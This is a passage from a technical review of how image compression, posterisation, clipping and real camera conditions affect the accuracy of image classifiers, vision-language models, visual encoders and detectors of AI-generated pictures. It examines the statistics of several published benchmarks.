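The placement of the levels mattered more than their number for a program that estimates motion between two pictures. Its error was 0.54 with an 8-bit linear converter and 0.38 with a 2-bit logarithmic one. The program uses hand-designed features and was not retrained, so it probably did better because the logarithmic values were spread more like those of a finished picture. When Buckler and colleagues instead fitted the levels to the typical spread of brightness in photographs, 4 bits were generally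 enough.

Posterisation rounds a finished picture to evenly spaced levels. In the shadows, its steps are finer than those of a linear converter but coarser than those of a logarithmic one. Rounding to five bits can therefore cause three different losses, depending on where the rounding happens and how the converter spaces its levels.

These results don't show how well an ordinary classifier would work with such a camera, because the networks had adapted to it. The simulation is also approximate. When Buckler and colleagues rebuilt the raw version of a photographed colour chart, the PSNR was 28.8 dB, about the same as for posterisation to eight levels. Some of that error may be a smooth colour shift, which a retrained network can easily correct for.

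*RAWDet-7* (2026) supports the main finding. It reports that networks using raw images reduced to 4 bits located objects as well as, or better than, networks trained on standard 8-bit images. Low bit depth alone therefore need not do much harm if the quantisation levels are well placed and the network has trained on them.

### Cheap sensors also clip

A cheap sensor may have a low dynamic range, meaning it can't record very dark and very bright areas in the same picture. Steffens, Messias and colleagues (2021), in *On Robustness of Robotic and Autonomous Systems Perception*, imitated this by clipping each picture's pixel values below the first quartile or above the third. This removed all differences within the darkest or brightest quarter of the pixels and left the other pixels unchanged.

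Unlike clipping, posterisation removes small differences in pixel value throughout the range. If a person stands in front of a bright window, clipping the highlights erases the view outside and leaves the face intact. Posterisation keeps some of the view but puts false edges on the face.

ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet's validation images fell from 66.8% to 60.3% with clipped highlights, 59.3% with clipped shadows, and 56.8% under JPEG at quality 15. It fell to 12.6% when Steffens and colleagues turned 30% of the pixels black or white, as defective sensor cells might. Few cameras in use have that many dead cells, but changing just 5% of the pixels cut the accuracy of VGG-16, an older network, from 61.2% to 43.6%.

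NASNetLarge, the most accurate of the ten networks Steffens and colleagues tested, was over 77% accurate with either kind of clipping. Its printed accuracy under JPEG is exactly 50.0%, with the correct label among its top five guesses for exactly 100% of the pictures. Those round numbers look like a mistake, especially since Steffens and colleagues describe the network as robust to lossy compression.

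### Photographs from a real camera

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) tested networks on real photographs in which the subject and framing stayed the same. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room at Seoul National University and photographed each one many times, varying the room light and the camera's shutter speed, aperture and ISO (the sensor's sensitivity). The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. The table gives accuracy over 200 classes.

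| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2, largest | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

With the same camera and the room light on, ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 79.0% at the best settings, which did little harm, to 4.5% at the worst. ResNet-50 also did poorly with automatic exposure, perhaps because a bright screen in a dark room is an unusual scene for automatic metering. Bad exposure, noise and motion blur clearly did much more damage here than any loss of colour levels in an ordinary 8-bit file.

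Baek and colleagues also tested whether training on software corruptions helps with real photographs. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and measured its accuracy on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES. The mild alterations in the second row include posterisation, colour changes and the inversion of bright values. The strong ones are AugMix and a similar method, DeepAugment.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
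|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With mild alterations | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| With mild and strong alterations | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, half of the pictures from ImageNet-ES | 51.8% | 55.8% |

The strong alterations raised accuracy under software corruptions by about 6 points but slightly lowered it on real photographs. Training on other real photographs raised accuracy on real photographs by about 6 points. The mild alterations gave a small gain that can't be credited to posterisation alone, but when the training set already contained real photographs, adding them lowered accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 55.8% to 54.5%.

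Photographs of a screen differ from photographs of most objects because a screen gives off light rather than only reflecting it. A second dataset, from Baek, Han and colleagues' *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), addresses this with 192,000 photographs taken under six kinds of lighting. The subjects were printed pictures, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025). The researchers chose camera settings using each network's own confidence, which improved accuracy by up to 47.58%. The best settings differed between networks, so whether a sensor is poor or good depends on the classifier.

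### Do synthetic corruptions predict real ones?

The networks that do best under an operator could also do best in practice, even if the operator looks unrealistic. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this for networks that divide street scenes into road, cars, people and so on. They measured each network's performance under ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, at severity 3, and on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

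Average performance under the synthetic corruptions correlated with performance on the real photographs at 0.759, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The individual pairs varied widely:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic snow predicted the effects of real snow well even though it looks different to people, and synthetic frost predicted the effects of real fog better than synthetic fog did. Visual resemblance is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting real effects. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, matches the appearance of its synthetic rain and snow to real photographs, but it also notes that this doesn't show whether networks would rank the same way on real images.

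The correlation of 0.759 may arise in large part because better networks tend to do better on both sets of pictures. Taori and colleagues' much lower figure for classifiers, 0.24, excludes that influence. A high correlation also reflects the order of the networks, not how much performance they lose. JPEG was one of the 15 corruptions in Agnihotri and colleagues' average, but the real photographs included no matching set of badly compressed pictures. The test did not include posterisation, so how well it predicts performance with poor sensors remains unknown.

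### JPEG in archives

The case for JPEG is stronger because many archives store JPEG files. If a tester knows which encoder and quality setting an archive used, they can apply the same compression and reproduce its effects almost exactly.

In digital pathology, scanners photograph tissue samples under a microscope. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, included JPEG as one of nine faults, to imitate the effects of different storage formats. They showed experts 135 degraded versions of a few pictures from each of two datasets. The experts thought that 127 from the first dataset and 130 from the second could occur in practice, and they correctly recognised 118 and 127.

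For cervical cells, the benchmark also helped to predict which networks would do well in other hospitals. Error on clean validation pictures had almost no correlation with error on the hospitals' pictures (−0.02), while error on degraded validation pictures had a correlation of 0.45. The paper's introduction gives these figures for the other dataset, of lymph-node tissue, but its detailed results and graphs give them for cervical cells. The 0.45 is for all nine faults together, so it doesn't show how much JPEG contributed.

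A test with ordinary JPEG also can't stand in for every format used to store slides. Zhang, Sun and colleagues list JPEG 2000, JPEG-XR, H.265 and JPEG-LS as other common methods. JPEG 2000 doesn't use blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so it produces no blocking, and JPEG-LS can store a picture without any loss.

Even in an archive of ordinary JPEG files, pictures have rarely been compressed only once before they reach the classifier, because programs crop, resize and resave them. Repeating the same compression normally changes little. But if the picture is first cropped starting three pixels into a block, the new block grid no longer lines up with the old one, and the second compression introduces new errors.

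Shrinking a picture after compressing it usually makes the damage milder. Steffens and colleagues compressed pictures at quality 15 before shrinking them, and ResNet-50 lost 10 points of accuracy. In ImageNet-C, where compression comes after shrinking and quality 15 is the middle setting, ResNet-50 lost 22.8 points on average. The two tests differ in other ways, but a tester who wants to imitate an archive should copy the order of operations as well as the quality setting.

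A classifier can be robust to JPEG compression without being robust to the flaws of a camera. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a plant-disease classifier that was 99.6% accurate on clean pictures. It stayed above 95% through the first four levels of JPEG compression and fell to 67.8% at the fifth. It did much worse with noise and changes in exposure. Its developers say this is because the training pictures were JPEG files taken under controlled light, so the classifier was used to compression but not to strong noise or bad exposure.

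### The case for simple operators

Tests with real cameras are slow. Baek, Park and colleagues paused for at least a second between camera settings, which adds up to more than 50 hours for their manual photographs alone. A computer can posterise or compress the same number of pictures in minutes, and anyone with the code and the originals can repeat the test exactly.

Simple operators also isolate one factor. Posterisation with middle rounding changes little except the number of levels, so it is a good test of whether a network needs smooth gradations, even though it is a poor model of a sensor.

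A simulation can be more realistic than posterisation and still take little compute. Buckler and colleagues' tool converts all of CIFAR-10 in an hour on an eight-core computer. It can't restore gradations lost in the original 8-bit files, but testing 4-bit or 5-bit sensors doesn't require them.

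## VLM-RobustBench: both operators on vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) tested 11 vision-language models on 49 kinds of alteration, including JPEG compression and posterisation.

### Two question sets and 133 settings

The models have 4 to 30 billion parameters and come from four open-weight families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. Two of the Qwen models reason at length before they answer. Saxena and colleagues report those separately, so the averages below cover the other nine. Forty-two of the alterations come in three strengths, and the other seven, such as greyscale and flipping, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings per model.

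The questions are multiple choice. MMBench mainly tests what a model can see, for example with questions that compare two objects. MMMU-Pro has specialist questions on subjects from music to pharmacy, with ten options each. To save computing time, Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each set, which they report as 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. But the published MMMU-Pro accuracies are inconsistent with 532 questions. For example, no number of correct answers out of 532 gives the published 31.5%, whereas all nine models' scores are possible with 324 questions.

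| Operator | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality setting | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Posterisation, bits per channel | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Posterisation, levels per channel | 64 | 16 | 4 |

The posterisation settings are specified in bits, so the code probably drops bits as Pillow's function does. At four levels per channel, this also darkens the picture by about 32 points on the 255-point scale. The darkening should matter little, because cutting brightness to a tenth lowered these models' accuracy by only 1.6 to 4 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

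### JPEG cost almost nothing on MMBench

The table gives the loss of MMBench accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three models in each family.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL, low | Middle | High | InternVL3.5, low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Pixelation | 0.16 | 0.35 | 6.06 | 0.55 | 1.60 | 12.97 |
| Shot noise | 0.55 | 2.19 | 5.12 | 3.28 | 5.98 | 12.39 |
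| Frosted-glass blur | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 | 9.81 | 8.28 | 7.11 |
| Upsampling | 2.31 | 13.05 | 28.65 | 3.83 | 17.55 | 30.56 |

Greyscale lowered scores by an average of 3.2 points across the nine models, about ten times the drop that JPEG at quality 20 caused in the Qwen family. Strong upsampling lowered each model's score by between 26 and 34 points. That is odd, because an enlarged picture contains everything the original did. The published settings give only the scale factor, which is 6 at the highest strength. Either the models handle very large pictures badly or the code also does something else, such as cropping the picture back to its original size.

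The JPEG losses are too small to distinguish from zero. Each Qwen figure is based on about 2,600 answers, so the three losses amount to roughly five, seven and eight extra mistakes. Such small counts may also be why the two families have identical losses at the two milder settings.

Counting the answers that changed gives a better estimate of the uncertainty. At quality 20, between 0.8% of questions (Molmo2-4B) and 4.3% (Gemma 3) went from right to wrong. For the Qwen models the share was about 1.4%, or 12 questions per model. Since their net loss was 0.31 points, about ten other questions per model must have gone from wrong to right. If borderline answers flip at random, chance could produce a net change of about nine questions in either direction. The results are therefore consistent with no loss, but they make a loss of more than about 1.5 points unlikely for these models. Flips that cancel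 out in one model's average can still change the ranking of closely matched models.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models are sensitive to changes in spatial structure. Most such models use a vision transformer, which processes pictures in patches. Stretching and resampling disturb the content of those patches, while JPEG leaves objects where they were. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some operations that move nothing also lowered scores. Solarising, which inverts all values above a threshold, lowered them by 5.6 points on average even in its mildest version, and inverting all the colours lowered them by 10.1. Both operations turn light areas dark, which JPEG doesn't do, so the models seem to depend on the order of tones as well as the position of objects.

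### Posterisation has only an upper limit

Saxena and colleagues don't give a separate figure for posterisation, but they list the five most harmful alterations for each model at each strength, and posterisation is never among them. It therefore harms each model no more than the fifth alteration on that model's list does. Averaging the losses from those fifth-ranked alterations over the nine models gives an upper limit on the average loss from posterisation on MMBench.

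| Levels per channel | Fifth-place loss, lowest and highest model | Upper limit for the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.6 and 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 16 | 4.1 and 7.3 points | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 5.7 and 12.7 points | 9.5 points |

The limit shows that posterisation does little harm at 64 levels, but it is too loose to be useful at four, where the true loss could be anywhere from close to zero to three times that of greyscale. Posterisation may well do less harm than solarising because, like JPEG, it keeps objects in place and doesn't swap light and dark. Histogram equalisation, which also changes tones while keeping their order, caused a loss of 3.5 points. Saxena and colleagues planned to release their complete results, which would show the actual loss from posterisation.

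### How much detail do the questions need?

Pixelation gives an idea of how much fine detail the MMBench questions require. At half the original resolution, the Qwen models lost 0.35 points. At a fifth, where only one twenty-fifth of the separate pixel values remain, they still answered about 84% of the questions correctly. Most of the questions evidently depend on large shapes and colours, which JPEG at quality 20 preserves, so the JPEG result is weak evidence of how well the same models would read small print in a compressed scan.

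A model can sometimes answer a question without the picture, using the wording of the question and the options or knowledge of the subject. Saxena and colleagues ran every model with the images removed and called the difference from its normal score the visual gain. On MMBench, average accuracy fell from about 88% to 41%, a visual gain of 46.7 points. On MMMU-Pro, it fell from 36% to 24%, a gain of only 11.9 points.

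This hides visual damage on MMMU-Pro. If removing the picture altogether costs 12 points, ruining it will usually cost no more than that. Strong upsampling cost between 6 and 13 points there, which looks mild next to the 26 to 34 points on MMBench. Saxena and colleagues correct for this by dividing each loss by the visual gain:

relative corruption error = 100% × loss of accuracy / visual gain.

By this measure, strong upsampling removed a similar share of the pictures' benefit on both benchmarks (66% on MMBench and 73% on MMMU-Pro). JPEG at quality 20 removed about 0.6% of the benefit for the Qwen models on MMBench.

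The correction becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. Pictures raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score on MMMU-Pro by 7.1 points, or 23 questions out of 324, so one question more or less changes the relative error by over 4%.

Extra reasoning didn't make up for degraded images. On MMBench, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost an average of 1.8 points over all 133 settings when it reasoned at length and about 1.9 when it answered directly. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.0 points when it reasoned at length and about 2.5 when it answered directly.

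### Below quality 20

Quality 20 lies between the two mildest JPEG levels of ImageNet-C. Vision-language models do fail under much harsher compression. Zhang and colleagues tested slightly older models at quality settings from 1 to 6. Averaged over that range, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost between 11 and 25 points on MMBench, the benchmark on which quality 20 did almost no harm. The accuracy of one of the four, Qwen-Chat-7B, fell from 36.7% at quality 6 to 27.7% at quality 1. Neither experiment covers the settings between 6 and 20, so they don't show where the heavy losses begin.

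JPEG compression harmed text reading more. Zhang and colleagues also used OCRBench, which has 1,000 pictures of signs, documents and handwriting and awards a point for each correct answer. Qwen-Chat-7B scored 311 at JPEG quality 6 and 173 at quality 1. With the neural codec ELIC it scored 467, from files less than half the size of the JPEG ones. JPEG uses bits inefficiently at such low settings, so part of this damage comes from the format rather than from small file size.

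Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested settings in between. Two sizes of Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, chose from four names for the food in each of 100 photographs, at JPEG qualities of 30, 15 and 7. Both stored their weights in 4 bits to save memory. At quality 7, the smaller model was 13 points less accurate than the larger one, although Ferdous describes accuracy as nearly insensitive to JPEG. In all other conditions except severe glare and severe low light, the gap was at most 5 points, so the harshest JPEG setting must have lowered the smaller model's accuracy by at least 8 points more than the larger one's. With 100 photographs, 8 points is eight answers, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

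### Does the model know that it can't see?

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a sign that the model may be wrong, because a person can then check the picture. One way to get that sign is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) did this with three commercial models now of historical interest (GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus). They degraded pictures with JPEG, blur or noise at five strengths and asked 36 easy questions and 29 hard ones.

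On the easy questions, average stated confidence was higher than accuracy for every model and every kind of damage. As the pictures got worse, accuracy fell but confidence hardly changed. JPEG was the mildest of the three kinds of damage. More compression widened the gap between confidence and accuracy only slightly on easy questions, but clearly on hard ones. In one case, GPT-4V was shown a slightly noisy picture of a sheep with an ear tag and asked what was on the sheep. It replied with 95% confidence that there was nothing unusual.

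Ferdous compared a model's stated confidence with the average probability it assigned to the words of its answer. Each signal's score is how often it was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores are averages over clean pictures and six kinds of damage, including JPEG.

| Qwen2-VL version | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Word probability |
|---|---|---|---|
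| 2 billion parameters, 16-bit weights | 90.4% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2 billion parameters, 4-bit weights | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7 billion parameters, 4-bit weights | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Stated confidence was nearly useless for picking out mistakes, whereas word probability worked well in the larger model. That model made only six or seven mistakes per hundred pictures on average, and probably fewer under mild JPEG compression, so the values for single conditions are rough.

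Ferdous also shows how a common measure, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can mislead. The first version's gap was only about one percentage point. But a model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has no gap, even though its confidence doesn't show which answers to check.

### Same answer, weaker support

Compression can also lower the probability a model assigns to the right answer without changing the model's answer. Swingler's probability profiles record this kind of damage. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) measured such shifts in 13 models under 19 corruptions at five strengths in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*.

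Sui and colleagues found that 23% of the answers that were right on clean pictures became wrong when the pictures were corrupted, and 10% of the wrong answers became right. Answers changed more often than they would on ordinary questions, because the team picked 849 questions out of 4,000 partly for how easily corruption changed the answers of three small models.

When the model's answer stayed correct, the probability it gave that answer fell by only about 2 percentage points on average. Sui and colleagues stress this hidden drop, which may be serious for particular pictures but is small on average compared with the damage from answers that change. Their published averages combine all 19 corruptions, so they don't show how much JPEG contributes.

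### When a degraded picture scores higher

Accuracy sometimes rises when the picture gets worse. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models with noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog, but not with JPEG or posterisation. The table gives accuracy on MathVista, which asks mathematical questions about figures and photographs, and on TextVQA, which requires reading text in a picture.

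| Model | MathVista, clean | MathVista, degraded | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 23.3% | 24.1% to 24.8% | 58.2% | 53.2% to 57.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.5% | 25.2% to 30.7% | 63.8% | 51.5% to 62.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-3B | 61.6% | 52.9% to 61.6% | 77.9% | 54.2% to 73.7% |

Xing and colleagues suggest that degradation can remove distracting detail, and LLaVA-v1.5-7B's attention did become more concentrated on parts of the picture as damage increased. But the two models that gained on MathVista already got most of the questions wrong. The much better Qwen model never gained, and none of the three gained on TextVQA, where the picture is essential. This suggests that many of the gains come from unstable guesses that happen to be right. Sui and colleagues conclude much the same from their probabilities, since the corruptions that corrected some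 wrong answers did more damage to right ones.

In an extreme case from Saxena and colleagues' results, Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher on degraded MMMU-Pro pictures than on clean ones in 74% of the 133 settings. This is weaker evidence that damage helps than it looks, because all 133 comparisons use the same clean score. The average gain was about half a point, or one or two questions. If the model missed two questions by chance in the clean run, most of the degraded runs would look like improvements.

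### Commercial models

There is little evidence on commercial models, and it quickly goes out of date. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) estimates how much an image can be distorted before each model detects a difference. In a test with 14 kinds of question, JPEG compression below that threshold changed none of the answers from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 16% of those from the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each model was tested at its own compression level, so these figures don't rank the models by robustness.

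*Seeing is Coding* (2026) tested somewhat newer models on pictures of program code at various compression ratios. At a ratio of 8, Gemini-3-Pro answered 79.5% of questions about the code correctly, compared with 74.8% when given the code as plain text. GLM-4.6v fell from 72.6% with uncompressed pictures to 39.7%. This evidence is indirect, since these ratios don't correspond to JPEG quality settings, but it suggests that the best models can read compressed pictures that weaker ones can't.

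None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues left commercial models out because of the cost, and Sui and colleagues because such models often don't provide their probabilities. The code that Sui and colleagues released can estimate these probabilities by asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers, but this costs more.

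## Mild JPEG compression that changes results

JPEG compression at quality 20 barely lowered vision-language models' scores on MMBench. On some other tasks, compression too mild for most people to notice can change a ranking or a label. The effect depends on how much fine detail the task needs and whether the model has learned to use the traces that compression leaves.

### A ranking that moves at quality 90

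BLINK is a set of visual tests that people solve at a glance. Its relative-depth task is to pick which of two points marked in a picture is closer to the camera. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave this task to nine vision-language models, among them GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small open models. They used the default encoding and JPEG qualities of 90, 80 and 70, with the same questions and prompts each time. The models' ranking changed considerably between settings. On MME, a benchmark that depends more on general knowledge, only one pair of models swapped places.

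Feng and colleagues publish only ranks for this experiment, so the changes in accuracy behind them are unknown and may be tiny. The default scores they give elsewhere for the same task are all multiples of 1/85, which suggests a test of 85 questions. If so, Llama 4 Scout got 76 right. The next five models got between 64 and 66, so two questions separate second place from sixth. Two more models got 60 and 61, and Gemma 3 got 45.

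If re-encoding changes whether a model is right on four of the 85 questions, and each change is as likely to help as to hurt, the model's score has a 5 in 8 chance of moving by two questions or more. A fall of two questions would take a model from joint second to the bottom of that group of five. A model can also change rank without changing any answers, because other models' scores change. Sampling error is larger still, since a score of 77% on 85 questions has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. A different set of questions could easily have put the five models in another order.

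The paper's introduction describes the effects of JPEG compression as statistically significant, but the reported significance tests compare marker styles. The effects of marker style are much better supported. Drawing squares instead of circles around the two points cut InternVL3-8B's score from 65 to 54 and moved it from joint fourth to eighth. A simple control for JPEG would be to send every model the same files twice. Commercial models can answer the same question differently each time, and any changes in ranking between identical runs would show how much change to expect from chance.

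Arithmetic also partly explains the contrast with MME. A score based on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 5 points when the model gets half of them right, but 3 points when it gets 90% right. Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from MME and from their own larger collections of marked pictures, and the scores varied much less on MME.

JPEG may still do some real harm on BLINK, because the usual marker is a small red circle with a label above it, and JPEG blurs small patches of colour more than differences in brightness. If damage to the markers causes this harm, drawing them after compression should remove it. Feng and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish clean pictures and marker coordinates separately, which would make this test easy. They also recommend fixing the JPEG quality or using a lossless format, and treating models as tied when their confidence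 intervals overlap substantially.

### What an encoder records about the file

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, by Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), provides better evidence that models are sensitive to mild compression. Ramos and colleagues tested 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other programs to use. Some had been trained on labelled pictures, some on pictures alone, and some, like CLIP, on pictures with captions.

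Researchers recompressed ImageNet pictures at quality 75, 85 or 95, with colour at either full or reduced resolution, giving six settings. They assigned each training picture one of the six at random, so the setting was unrelated to the picture's content. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, to identify the setting. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time, but the probe was right more than 80% of the time with some of the caption-trained encoders. The encoders trained on pictures alone generally gave the lowest scores.

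An encoder could record the compression setting without any effect on recognition. To test whether it does affect recognition, Ramos and colleagues labelled each test picture using the training pictures with the most similar embeddings, and varied which training pictures shared its compression setting.

Suppose an encoder gives a picture of a fox a similarity of 0.80 to other foxes and 0.77 to dogs, and sharing a JPEG setting adds 0.05 to the similarity. If only the dog pictures share the test picture's setting, their similarity rises to 0.82 and the fox is labelled "dog". If only the other fox pictures share it, their similarity rises to 0.85 and the correct label's lead grows. If all the training pictures have one setting and the test picture has another, the similarities don't change and the fox is still labelled correctly.

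Accuracy rose or fell markedly when compression correlated with the label. It fell only slightly when all the training pictures had one setting and the test picture had another, which is how most robustness tests work, so such tests can miss the problem. JPEG compression had a larger effect than sharpening or resizing, and caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive. The correlation was artificial, because Ramos and colleagues built a separate training set for every test picture, but a weaker one could arise whenever the pictures of one class come from a single website or camera.

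The type of camera had a similar effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a fairly recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder was given one photograph and had to find its partner in a collection. Every encoder did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. Some that were otherwise almost perfect found the partner less than 85% of the time in this case.

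Training on altered images can weaken these traces. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. With these changes, the probe became much worse at predicting the compression setting, and compression affected the labels much less. Such training can't fully explain why some models have weaker traces, because SigLIP, another caption-trained model, also retains less information about JPEG compression, although its training did not include such heavy changes.

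### Detectors of AI-generated pictures

Mild compression can affect detectors of AI-generated pictures, which depend on faint traces, more than it affects a classifier of animals. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested five detectors, without retraining them, on 20 sets of pictures from the AIGIBench benchmark. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on real pictures and the accuracy on generated ones. Guessing scores 50%.

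| Detector | Quality 100 | Quality 90 | Quality 70 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 70.6% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 72.0% | 71.1% | 67.7% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 82.0% | 77.2% | 74.2% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 89.1% | 85.8% | 81.9% |
| CuRe | 92.8% | 93.1% | 92.7% | 91.7% |

DDA and GAPL lost 2 to 3 points at JPEG quality 90 and 9 to 11 at quality 50. CuRe, the paper's own method, lost only about 1 point at quality 50, so compression at that level leaves enough evidence to identify most of these pictures. Much of the other detectors' loss must come from the particular traces they use.

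How well a detector handles JPEG compression also depends on which generator made the image. *DailyBench* (2026) tests FPD, a detector trained on images from the generator Qwen-Image. At quality 50, FPD was still almost perfect on images from Qwen-Image and two commercial generators, but its accuracy was 82% on FLUX.2 and 74% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### File format as a learned cue

Photographs usually reach a dataset as JPEG files, while researchers often save generated pictures as PNG, a lossless format. A detector trained on these files to tell the two apart can succeed by recognising JPEG compression. It will mistake a JPEG-compressed generated picture for a photograph, and may mistake a photograph without JPEG compression for a generated picture.

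In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage, a large and widely used dataset, learn to use JPEG compression as a sign of a real photograph. The dataset's photographs come from ImageNet, mostly at JPEG quality 96, and its generated pictures are uncompressed. When the researchers compressed the generated pictures, even at quality 95, the detectors classified many more of them as photographs. Compression might have caused this by destroying traces left by the generators, so they also tested real photographs of faces that had been stored without loss. One detector classified 80.4% of these as real in PNG format, 94.8% at JPEG quality 95 and 100% at quality 60.

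JPEG compression can't destroy a generator's traces in a real photograph, because there are none, but it can remove natural fine texture that a detector might mistake for them. Retraining helps settle the matter. Grommelt and colleagues built a training set with only quality-96 photographs and compressed the generated pictures to the same quality. The table gives accuracy averaged over every pairing of training and test generators.

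| Quality of the test pictures | Trained on ordinary GenImage | Trained with all pictures at quality 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

At quality 95, removing the difference in format raised accuracy by 13 points. At quality 60, the retrained detectors' accuracy was still close to chance. The training set contained no images compressed that strongly, so it is unclear whether compression had removed the traces or the detectors had not learned to find them.

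Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, isolated the effect of format more directly. They trained three detectors on the same 800 photographs and 800 matching generated pictures, and changed only the compression. They then compressed separate test pictures at a range of qualities and measured the score shift, the change in the probability a detector assigns to "AI-generated".

| Training pictures | Average shift, photographs | Average shift, generated pictures |
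|---|---|---|
| Both kinds compressed at random qualities | +0.077 | −0.030 |
| Photographs at quality 80, generated pictures uncompressed | −0.489 | −0.571 |
| Photographs uncompressed, generated pictures at quality 80 | +0.624 | +0.252 |

If compression only removes useful detail, a detector should become less certain about both kinds of picture, and the two shifts should have opposite signs, as they do in the first row. In the other two rows, both shifts have the same sign, towards whichever kind was compressed in training. Swapping which kind was compressed in training reversed the effect, which loss of detail can't explain. An ordinary robustness test, which compresses all the test pictures equally and reports accuracy, would have shown little difference between the second and third detectors.

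Ricker and colleagues also tested six published detectors. As compression increased, the scores of two of them, AIDE and SPAI, shifted strongly towards "real". On one pair of datasets, AIDE's accuracy rose. That can happen when a detector initially misclassifies many photographs as generated, because shifting every score towards "real" then corrects more mistakes than it causes. B-Free, whose developers designed its training set to avoid such differences, was stable under mild and moderate compression.

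The score shift can be misleading for a detector that relies only on generators' traces. Once compression has removed those traces, the detector will classify a generated picture as real, while its scores for photographs hardly change. Because the two shifts don't cancel out, this would appear in Ricker and colleagues' summary measure as a bias towards "real", although the cause is lost evidence. The shift for photographs is therefore worth examining separately.

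### A sorting test for household waste

File quality can also become a cue in ordinary classification. For *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026) collected 4,160 pictures of 172 pieces of household and medical waste in Bangladesh, in 23 classes. Most of the pictures are about 3,000 pixels wide or more, but all the pictures of malta (a kind of sweet orange) peel are small, low-resolution files. A network could learn to label any poor-quality picture "malta peel".

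To check for this, Jahan and colleagues either re-encoded the test pictures at JPEG quality 30 or shrank them to 96 pixels and enlarged them again. None of the test pictures showed an object from the training set. A network that used poor quality as a cue should have mistaken other waste for malta peel. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines missed items and false alarms for each class, then averages over the classes.

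| | ConvNeXt-T | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, original pictures | 97.99% | 97.43% |
| Macro-F1, JPEG quality 30 | 96.71% | 96.06% |
| Macro-F1, 96 pixels | 96.37% | 94.71% |
| Pictures of other waste newly labelled malta peel | 0 | 4 |

Zero and four are very low counts in a collection with about 4,000 pictures of other waste. They are good evidence that neither network treats poor quality in general as a sign of malta peel. The fall in macro-F1 alone would not have shown this, because a drop of 1.3 points could come from lost detail or from a shortcut. Distinguishing the two requires checking which classes the misclassified pictures were assigned to.

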